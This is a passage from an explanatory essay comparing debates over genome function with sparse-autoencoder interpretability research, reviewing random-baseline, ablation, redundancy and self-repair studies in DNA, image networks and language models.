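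The same DNA thus has high baseline activity in yeast and almost none in mouse stem cells, so activity is much weaker evidence of function in yeast. But Camellato and colleagues tested one stretch of DNA in one type of mammalian cell, and they warn that other cells may behave differently. In fruit flies, random sequences rarely switch on a gene in early embryos but often do in later ones, according to a review by Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about 10 percent of short random sequences work as promoters without any evolution.

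### How the choice of null changes the answer

A null model is a randomised version of a system that shows how much activity arises without function. Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, built several for the whole human genome. Nobody can yet put an entire randomised genome into a cell, so they used Puffin-D, a neural network that predicts from a DNA sequence where transcription will start. It correctly predicted that transcription would not start anywhere in the reversed DNA that Camellato and colleagues had tested. In the natural genome, it predicted close to the 2,218,983 start sites found in one laboratory experiment.

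| Version of the genome | What it preserves | Predicted start sites | Share of the natural total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Everything | 2,258,412 | 100% |
| Reversed | The order of bases, but backwards | 522,771 | 23% |
| Pairs shuffled within 100 bases | Local frequencies of neighbouring pairs | 444,570 | 20% |
| Pairs shuffled within 100,000 bases | Broad frequencies of neighbouring pairs | 17,272 | 0.8% |
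| Single bases shuffled within 100 bases | Local frequencies of A, C, G and T | 8,498 | 0.4% |
| Single bases shuffled within 100,000 bases | Broad frequencies of A, C, G and T | 101 | 0.004% |

The natural genome has about 4 times as many predicted start sites as the reversed one and about 22,000 times as many as the most thoroughly shuffled one. The reversed genome keeps the patchy composition of real DNA, in which only some regions are rich in G and C, so the first ratio measures what the exact sequence adds to that composition. The most thorough shuffle also destroys the patchiness, so the second ratio includes the effect of the patchiness as well as that of the exact sequence.

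The predictions also help explain the silent DNA in mouse cells. In the reversed genome, start sites form clusters about 66,000 bases apart on average. If the clusters were scattered at random, a stretch of 101,000 bases would contain none about 22 percent of the time, so one silent stretch is compatible with modest background activity across the genome.

The DNA around the randomised sequence also matters. When Adey and colleagues shuffled only the repetitive parts of the genome, most of which come from transposable elements, Puffin-D predicted 255,512 start sites in those parts. When they shuffled the entire genome, it predicted 73 in the same parts. The first shuffle also kept each repeat's bases inside that repeat, which may account for some of the difference. The natural repeats have only 147,285 start sites, so transcription of transposable elements doesn't explain why the natural genome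 has more start sites than its nulls.

Adey and colleagues conclude that most transcription in the human genome is not background noise, but they don't conclude that it is functional. It could instead result from mutation bias, in which some mutations are more common than others. If the common ones tend to create sequences where transcription starts easily, the genome will accumulate start sites even if none of them has ever helped an organism. A shuffled genome lacks the patterns these mutations leave, so the natural genome will have more start sites even without selection. Nulls that preserved more of the natural composition tended to have more start sites, which fits this explanation. But the strongest known mutation bias in human DNA removes CG pairs, and removing them from the reversed *HPRT1* sequence did not make it active.

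Austen Ganley, one of the researchers, says in Cai (2026), *"Dark" or "Junk"?*, that further tests could put a limit on how much of all transcription mutation bias could explain, but could hardly settle the question for any one transcript. Even if selection is responsible, it may have favoured the act of transcription, which can push proteins off the DNA, rather than the resulting RNA. The predictions also count start sites, not the share of the genome that cells transcribe, so the 77 percent of sites above the reversed baseline is not an estimate of how much DNA is functional.

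Selection can also lower activity. *De novo promoters emerge more readily from random DNA*, a study of *E. coli*, starts from the finding that the bacterium's genome has more promoters than chance would produce. Li and colleagues then mutated 225 genomic and 60 random sequences that had no promoter activity. New promoters arose about three times as readily in the random sequences, which they take as a sign that evolution has removed sequences that could easily become active by accident. A system shaped by selection might therefore have less total activity than a random one and still contain many functional parts, which a comparison of totals would miss.

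### Randomising the model

The closest counterpart to random DNA in a normal cell is a network with random weights that processes normal text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks of this kind. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

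- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers that have the same average and spread
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained vectors for reading and scoring tokens
- the trained model with random noise in place of its input, so that a word gets a different vector every time it appears

The last version is a control in which labelling should fail, because nothing in the input stays the same from one use of a word to the next.

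The researchers had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels with fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. So label scores sometimes reflect training, but the difference shrank in the larger Pythia models, which are closer to the ones people use.

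Random networks can have features with good labels because the text already has structure. Suppose a token's vector x is a weighted sum of a few directions. We can write this as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the possible directions and z lists their weights, which are mostly zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but z is the same sparse list, so an SAE can find the new directions just as it could have found the old ones. Real layers are not this simple. Heap and colleagues tried small random networks with ReLU and found signs that these preserve sparse structure and may also add to it. They leave open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in full-sized models.

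An SAE can correctly find a feature in a random network that is active on the word "the", and the feature's label can be correct too, but training cannot have produced the feature. The result therefore mainly weakens label scores as evidence that a model has learned something.

The features did differ in another respect. For each feature, the researchers took its strongest examples and calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

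H = −Σ p log p

With logarithms to base 2, a feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from earlier layers to later ones, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract properties of the text. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

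Entropy cannot replace label scores, because the noise control also had high entropy. A feature that responds to nothing in particular activates on many different tokens. A feature is a better candidate for something the model learned if it activates on many different tokens and is also easy to label.

As with the genome, the result depends on what the null preserves. The re-randomised versions, which kept the size of the trained weights, resembled the trained model more than the version from before training did. The result also depends on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A random network is less likely to have a feature for a chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, because the concept depends on the arrangement of the whole board.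 A word, by contrast, is a sparse and meaningful unit before any network processes it.

A feature that exists before training may still acquire a function. If later layers learn to use the random network's feature for "the", and training then preserves the feature for that reason, this is exaptation, like the transposable elements that now regulate genes. The third view should count the feature's present use as a function, although training did not create it. Exceeding the untrained baseline is therefore good evidence that training did something, but a feature can be functional without exceeding that baseline.

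### Randomising the sparse autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. This tests the SAE rather than the model. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a normal one, a high score is poor evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features.

They first tested SAEs on artificial data with known answers. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so they had the right settings. The researchers measured how well the SAEs rebuilt the vectors by

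explained variance = 1 − average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − mean of x‖²

and compared each true direction with the most similar one in the dictionary.

In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK, one of the other three designs, recovered 3 of 3,200 directions and still explained about 67 percent of the variance.

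The low recovery in the realistic version is less surprising given how unevenly the directions occur. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common directions, and under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent account for about 55 percent of all activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data with these alone. But it then has to cover the rest with directions that correspond to nothing in the data, and a reader of the dictionary can't tell which entries these are. The equal-frequency result counts more heavily against the three designs, because they still rebuilt about two thirds of the variance even though BatchTopK, at least, found almost none of the real directions.

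The second experiment used real models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. The researchers gave the SAE's features random starting directions and limited how far training could move them, keeping each feature's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or more. They call this a soft-frozen decoder.

| Test | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
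| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing test checks whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others. For example, it replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The nearly random dictionary does as well on this test as the normal one, even though passing would seem to be evidence of the causal role that the second view requires. One likely reason is that the test involves learning which features to replace. With tens of thousands of directions available, this step can find a combination that has the right effect even if no single feature corresponds to "country".

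But a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction of length 1 can have a component of 0.8 along its random start and a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304-dimensional space used here, a random start is nearly at right angles to almost any meaningful direction, so each soft-frozen feature can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whatever direction training pushes it toward. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was also free to learn. Labels describe when features are active, so their high scores are not surprising.

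Stricter versions did worse. With completely fixed random directions, the SAE explained 58 percent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing. With a fixed random encoder, it explained 60 percent and scored 0.63, and only about 30 percent of its features had label scores above 0.7. These gaps show that learning contributes something the tests can detect. However, the SAE with completely fixed random directions matched the normal SAE at identifying a concept from a single feature, with both scoring 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary this large, some feature will match almost any concept by chance.

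They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend requiring new designs to beat these baselines by a wide margin. That is a fair reading of their evidence. Randomising the SAE tests whether the dictionary matches the model, while randomising the model tests whether the features result from its training. The two questions are easy to confuse, but a feature could pass either test and fail the other.

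### Features that recur across training runs

Training has no direct counterpart to conservation, but a rough one is to repeat training from a different random start and see whether the same feature comes back. Researchers can retrain either the SAE or the model, and the two experiments test different things.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained SAEs to see whether the same features would recur. For one SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features recurred in a run that differed only in its random start. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on activation, like those in the formulas above, were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

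Korznikov and colleagues observed that an SAE's error begins to level off during training while many of its directions are still close to where they started. This may explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different dictionaries. If small adjustments to a random dictionary are enough to rebuild the model's activity well, there is little reason to expect two runs to arrive at the same one.

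The language model is identical in both runs, so its training can't explain why a feature appears in only one dictionary. A feature that fails to recur is probably partly an accident of the SAE's random start. The model may still contain the information, which the second dictionary may divide up differently.

A feature that recurs across SAE training runs may still not result from the model's own training. Heap and colleagues found features tied to single tokens in random networks, and an SAE trained repeatedly on such a network would probably find features for the most common tokens every time. The recurrence rate in a trained model therefore needs to be compared with the rate in a randomised one. If, hypothetically, 30 percent of features recurred in the trained model and 25 percent in the randomised one, most of the recurrence would have nothing to do with what the model learned.

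Repeating the model's training is closer to evolutionary conservation. Two models that start from different random weights and learn from the same text are a little like two species that face the same environment. If both develop a feature for plural subjects, and neither had one before training, the feature is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. It could still be a side effect, since a side effect can recur if its cause recurs, just as every animal with a beating heart makes heart sounds.

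A feature that appears in only one model may still be useful there, since networks can solve the same problem in different ways. Testing for conservation in genomes can likewise miss functional sequences, such as the enhancer next to *HBG1*.

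## Whether interpretable features matter more when removed

The three views differ over what makes a feature functional. This difference would matter less in practice if the features with the clearest labels were also the ones a model depends on most, because clear labels would then help identify those features. Researchers can test whether this is true by removing features and measuring how much worse the model performs.

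Removing a strongly active feature changes the residual stream more than removing a weakly active one, regardless of their labels, so the better studies compare each feature with others that are about equally active. The results also depend on what kind of damage a study measures. A feature for French could be essential for writing French, yet removing it might barely change a model's average performance because most text isn't in French.

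### Silencing candidate enhancers

Biologists can run this kind of test on thousands of enhancers using CRISPR interference. They attach a protein that silences nearby DNA to a version of the protein Cas9 that can no longer cut DNA. A short guide RNA directs the pair to a chosen site, which stops working even though its sequence is unchanged. The biologists then check whether any nearby gene produces less RNA.

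In *A Genome-wide Framework for Mapping Gene Regulation via Cellular Genetic Screens*, Gasperini and colleagues (2019) silenced 5,920 candidate enhancers, chosen for their biochemical traces, in a line of human leukaemia cells. Each cell received a random combination of guides, and the researchers sequenced the RNA of 254,974 individual cells. For each candidate, they compared cells that had its guides with cells that didn't.

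They found 664 pairs of an enhancer and a gene it affects, 470 of them with high confidence. Because a candidate can appear in more than one pair, at most 11 percent of the candidates had a detectable effect, or 8 percent counting only the high-confidence pairs.

The true share is probably higher, because a screen like this can miss small effects and covers only one type of cell. *Multicenter Integrated Analysis of Noncoding CRISPRi Screens* (2024), a compilation by ENCODE researchers of 108 screens with more than 540,000 perturbations, notes that working regulatory elements often have weak effects. Still, silencing about nine in ten of these candidates had no detectable effect, even though they looked much more promising than most of ENCODE's original 80 percent.

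### Selective units in image networks

Researchers who study image classifiers had a similar argument before SAEs became common. Some units in these networks respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats, and many papers had highlighted such units. (A unit here is either a single neuron or a feature map, which is one detector applied across the whole image.) Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether the network relies on them more than on other units. They measured each unit's selectivity as

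selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a larger network for sorting photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar with mutual information, a measure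 that also counts information a unit carries about several classes. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network, but cautioned that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features in general.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the effects that matter. They trained AlexNet, an image network, to recognise 365 kinds of place, then removed units from it. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

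The two results are consistent because overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes. A drop of 0.2 points in the average is a total of 0.2 × 365 = 73 points across the classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on the waterfall class, when a unit for waterfalls was removed.

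Measuring damage by the worst-hit class exaggerates it somewhat, since with 365 classes, one will usually do worse by chance. But the worst-hit classes fit what the units detected. Removing the bed unit hurt places with beds, and removing a wheel unit hurt classes in which wheels are an important part. Across all units, selectivity predicted the size of the largest loss in any single class. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier finding that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy.

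Both studies took trained networks as they found them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead changed how much selectivity the networks learned, by adding a term to the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units, and a positive α encourages them. In one network trained on the ten-class photographs, the researchers reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing any accuracy. When they reduced it almost to zero, accuracy fell by about 2 points. In another network trained on a harder dataset, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tried.

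One network may depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, while another recognises them just as well without any unit for beds. An ablation therefore shows what a particular trained network relies on, but not that the task requires such a unit.

### Features for a single token

SAE features that respond to a single token are well suited to repeating the test, because their labels are hard to dispute. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features in public SAEs for six language models. For the ablations, they selected features whose direction matches the model's input vector for one token much better than its vectors for other tokens. About 23,000 features qualified, across seven pairings of a model with an SAE family.

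The researchers set each single-token feature to zero wherever it was active and measured the change in the logit of its token. As controls, they ablated other features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of that feature's. Removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant difference | Median change, single-token features | Median change, controls |
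|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

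The difference is reliable but usually tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.0024 lowers the token's odds by about a quarter of one percent. The typical effect is large only in Llama, at about 31 percent. With so many features and text positions, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

Some features have much larger effects than the median, and the size of the effect varies greatly with the kind of token and the layer. Removing a feature changed the logit by more than 0.1, enough to shift the odds by about 10 percent, for 58 percent of features for numbers, 38 percent of features for function words such as "the", and 13 percent of features for ordinary nouns, which made up half of the sample. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers changed the logit at least 13 times as much as those in the first quarter. Early ablations caused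 more disruption in the layers that followed.

Even the least active quarter of single-token features did more damage when removed than their matched controls, so greater activation does not explain the result. The choice of measure is a bigger problem, because Cho and colleagues judged the controls by their effect on the single-token feature's token, and there was little reason to expect the controls to affect it. A control feature for legal language might strongly affect legal words without changing the logit of "triangle". The study therefore shows that single-token features affect their own tokens more than the controls affect those same tokens, but not that they matter more to the model overall.

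Part of the effect may also come from how the researchers chose the features. They selected directions that resemble a token's input vector, and removing such a direction might lower that token's logit even if the feature responds to something else. To check, they compared the single-token features with new controls, the other features that most closely matched them in this resemblance. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested, but in the four Llama layers the controls' effects were 35 to 69 percent as large. The true share could be higher, because few features in Llama's SAEs were close matches.

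The effect of ablation also depends on which SAE the feature comes from. For the token "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating one SAE's feature lowered the logit by 0.38, while ablating another's lowered it by 2.72. The model and token were the same, so neither number simply measures how much the model relies on a feature for "al".

### Features with broader labels

Some features with broader labels also have large and specific effects. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* examines whether ablating features makes a model lose a capability, which is called *unlearning*. In Gemma 3, ablating a single feature specific to French suppressed the model's ability to write French but did not affect its understanding of French or its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

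This is similar to the bed unit. Someone who looked only at the MMLU score would conclude that the feature does nothing. The label "French" would also be a poor guide to the effect, because it covers both reading and writing French, and only writing suffered.

Other features have less effect than their labels suggest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines features that are active when models reason through problems. In a small experiment, steering with them barely changed results on the benchmarks tested. The paper suggests that these features may track simple patterns that often accompany reasoning, such as particular words. A feature for the word "therefore" would be active in many chains of reasoning, but strengthening it would not necessarily improve them.

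The difference may lie partly in how easily researchers can check a label. A simple program can test a label such as "French" or a single token against a lot of text. "Reasoning" is much harder to define, so a researcher can more easily mistake something that accompanies reasoning for reasoning itself.

### When the correct answer is known

The toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* had 8 dimensions for 32 known features, and it learned to represent only 22 of them. An SAE with 128 features then learned from the model's activations.

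The audit matches each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, and counts the true feature as recovered if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90. It then presents the true feature on its own 500 times and ablates the matching SAE feature. The audit labels an SAE feature causally inert if it is never active, since ablating it then can't change anything.

The audit covers two SAEs. One allows 4 active features per input and works well. The other allows 13, a number the researcher chose to get a poor SAE. The table gives the results of a repeat run with fixed settings, which anyone can reproduce.

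| | Good SAE | Deliberately poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered but inert | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |

In the good SAE, the typical ablation affected its target 134 times as much as it affected the other features on average. The abstract's figure of up to 77 percent of recovered features being inert comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE, in which 17 of 22 matches were inert. That figure counts the closest match for every true feature, however bad the match was, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as meeting the 0.90 threshold.

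The inert matches in the good SAE are surprising because their similarity is almost perfect, at 0.9997 and 0.9998. They occur because the toy model saves space by storing some pairs of features in opposite directions, one as d and the other as −d. The SAE learns one feature with direction d. The audit ignores the sign when it measures similarity, so this SAE feature looks like an almost perfect match for both. But ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the SAE feature is active only for the one stored as d.

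All five inert matches in the repeat run arose this way, and a matching rule that considered sign would have rejected them. They are therefore better evidence against the rule used, which ignored sign, than against SAE features. The SAE directions were still useful for steering, since pushing them in the negative direction raised the "inert" features with specificities of 203 and 310 in the good SAE.

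Among matches that activated, removing a closer match usually had a more specific effect. The correlation between similarity and the logarithm of specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. In this very favourable setting, correctly identifying a feature helps a lot in predicting the effect of removing it, but it helps less when the SAE is poor, which is when a check is most needed.

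The same paper reports a small test on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For each of 83 subjects, such as beekeeping and law, the researcher wrote 8 prompts about the subject and 8 that were not about it, and used the difference in average activity between the two sets as the subject's direction. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only 7 subjects had a match, and 1 of the 7 matches was inert. The median specificity was 1.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so the typical ablation affected its target subject little more than the others. Seven features are too few to estimate a rate, and the directions were rough guesses. Still, the test gives no evidence that the toy model's clean results carry over to real models.

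### Removing several features at once

Removing a single feature often has little effect because a network can spread one job over many parts. Morcos and colleagues found signs of this in image networks. As they removed more units, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned from correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood these removals better than the five that did worst. If good networks rely less on any one part, researchers may have to remove several parts together to see what those parts do.

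For each class of place, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Accuracy on the class fell by an average of 28 points after 5 removals and by more than 40 after 10, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. Because they chose the units by the effect of removing them, this shows that accuracy on a class depends heavily on a few units, but not that researchers could have identified those units by looking at what activates them.

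*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* comes closer to that, because it selects features by their activity. The experiment used three SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features, and four tasks in which the prompt tells the model what to do. For each task, the researchers took every feature that was active just before the answer on at least 90 percent of the prompts, and on most prompts of nearly every type. This gave sets of 4 to 78 features. They ablated each set as a whole, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

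For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, made up of other features that activate about as often and as strongly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost, with the average loss for the random sets in brackets.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the word that followed the same phrase earlier | 4.3 (1.7) | 34.9 (4.3) | 35.7 (4.2) |
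| Give the label that the prompt assigns to certain words | 23.5 (6.6) | 81.6 (6.4) | 80.1 (5.3) |
| Apply a rule about made-up categories | 28.7 (5.6) | 52.9 (4.3) | 82.1 (7.9) |
| Translate a word, following examples | 10.1 (1.3) | 27.1 (1.8) | 34.0 (2.5) |

Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 cases, often by a wide margin. In the TopK SAE, removing 9 of 65,000 features left the model with 18 percent accuracy on the second task. The controls may have been less frequent than the selected features. If the researchers measured frequency on the same prompts, hardly any other features could have been as frequent, because the selected sets already contained nearly all that passed the threshold. But a somewhat lower frequency is unlikely to explain why removing the controls lowered accuracy by 6 points while removing the selected features lowered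 it by 82.

This is the strongest evidence so far that patterns of activation can identify the parts a model depends on. But the experiment measured the effect of whole sets of features, which doesn't show whether every feature in a set contributes or only two or three do. The researchers also chose features for being consistently active on a task, not for having clear labels, so the experiment is better evidence for using activation as a guide than for relying on labels.

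The same features would probably look unimportant in a test like the one Cho and colleagues ran. When the researchers ablated the features one at a time and compared the effects across prompts, only 3 of 239 changed the logits in a consistent direction. This makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, because removing it should lower the logit of "apple" when the model has to copy "apple", and of "car" when it has to copy "car".

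### Comparing whole dictionaries

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with clearer features are also more useful. They trained 90 SAEs for three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with a detection test of the feature labels, and usefulness for steering with AxBench ratings.

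They then compared the SAEs in pairs, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Overall, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The relationship was strongest (τ = 0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active at a time. Among SAEs with about 520 or 820 active features, it was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero.

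Wang and colleagues also looked for the features in each SAE that steer best. Their method strengthens a feature and measures the change in

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. They kept the features that changed C most in either direction. This improved steering scores by 53 percent on average over selection by output score, a measure of how strongly a feature promotes its own tokens. Once they had selected features in this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

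They conclude that interpretability may be irrelevant for the best steering features, or even harmful. The evidence for harm is weak. The study compares SAEs rather than individual features, and an SAE with clearer features on average could still steer best with its least clear ones, or the reverse. Picking the best features from every SAE may also have made the SAEs more alike, leaving smaller differences for interpretability to predict. The study also tested only steering, not removal.

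Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared sparse autoencoders of increasing size for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and found that larger ones didn't contain proportionally more features with large effects.

| | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that are active at least occasionally | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
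| Features with an estimated effect above a fixed threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

The figure of 328 has no meaning by itself because the researchers set the threshold so that 2 percent of features in the smallest SAE would pass. The important result is the drop in the share of active features above the threshold, from about 2 percent to 0.6 percent.

Many of the additional features may still be useful, because larger SAEs often split a general feature into several specific ones. If a feature with an effect of 1.0 splits into four with an effect of 0.25 each, one feature exceeds a threshold of 0.5 before the split and none do after it, although the model is the same. The estimates are also rough, since they rely on gradients and had a correlation of only 0.36 with the effects measured by setting features to zero. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the number of active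 features as a count of the parts that matter, much as the amount of DNA in a lungfish is a poor guide to its number of functional elements.

### Total damage and specific damage

Much of the apparent disagreement in this evidence arises because "matter more" can mean either a larger effect where a feature is active or a larger average effect over all text. Suppose one feature is active on one token in 10,000, and ablating it raises the model's prediction error by 0.5 on those tokens. The average increase over all text is 0.00005. A second feature is active on half of all tokens, and ablating it raises the error by 0.001 on those tokens, for an average increase of 0.0005. Ablating the second feature raises total error ten times as much, although the first has 500 times the effect on the tokens where it is active.

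Features with precise labels tend to be active on few inputs, because a precise label usually describes something rare. Removing one therefore often does less total damage than removing a feature that is active nearly everywhere and hard to describe. Selectivity in image networks followed this pattern. It had little or negative correlation with overall damage but was clearly related to damage to particular classes.

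The evidence mostly suggests that removing interpretable features does more damage to the specific behaviour their labels describe. Removing the bed unit hurt bedrooms, removing the French feature stopped the model writing French, and removing single-token features affected their own tokens more than removing equally active controls did. But the typical effect of a single-token feature was very small, and researchers chose to report the striking cases. None of these studies shows that removing clearly labelled features does more total damage than removing equally active features without clear labels.

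The closest thing to a direct comparison is the earlier finding by Paulo and colleagues that features with *low* label scores did slightly better when a model had to recognise their effects in steered text. That experiment used steering, so it doesn't show what removing the features would do.

A better test would compare pairs of features from the same SAE that are active equally often and equally strongly, where one has a high label score and the other a low one. Researchers would ablate each feature and measure how much the model's predictions change overall, which requires no label. To test for specific effects, they could instead pair two labelled features, such as one for French and one for legal language, and measure both behaviours after each ablation. If removing each feature harms only its own behaviour, each serves as the control for the other. Measuring both behaviours also prevents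 a feature from looking unimportant merely because researchers tested only the other feature's behaviour.

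## When an ablation result misleads

Even a carefully matched comparison is useful only if ablation measures what a feature does. An ablation can miss a function the feature has or suggest one it doesn't have.

### Redundant parts

Suppose a model's output is the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a and b are two features that both have the value 1. The sum is 2, so the output is 1. Removing either feature lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers the output to 0. A researcher who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on them.

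*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* describes a 2026 example with ultrasound videos of the heart. The models estimate what share of the blood in a ventricle, one of the heart's main chambers, leaves it with each beat. When the researchers removed the ventricle from the whole clip, they found that the estimate depended on it. But blanking it out in only the two frames that experts had marked changed the estimate no more than blanking out a control region (0.0173 against 0.0182). The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, so the two-frame result alone could wrongly suggest that the model ignores it.

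Biologists have a similar problem with conserved DNA. They have deleted stretches of mouse DNA that are identical in humans, mice and rats, and some of the resulting mice seemed healthy and bred normally. Selection has kept these sequences unchanged for tens of millions of years, so they very probably do something useful. A backup element may hide the effect of the loss, a weakness of deletion experiments that the ENCODE consortium described.

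### Self-repair

The rest of a network can also compensate for a part that has been removed, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them.

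In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer and each bring in their own information from earlier tokens. For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated when the head was removed. This self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later layers to compensate for them. One reason is that the model rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits. If removing a head makes the residual stream vector shorter, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

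Ablation can greatly understate a component's role when other components compensate for its removal. GPT-2 Small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads help to write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model favours the correct name over the other by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

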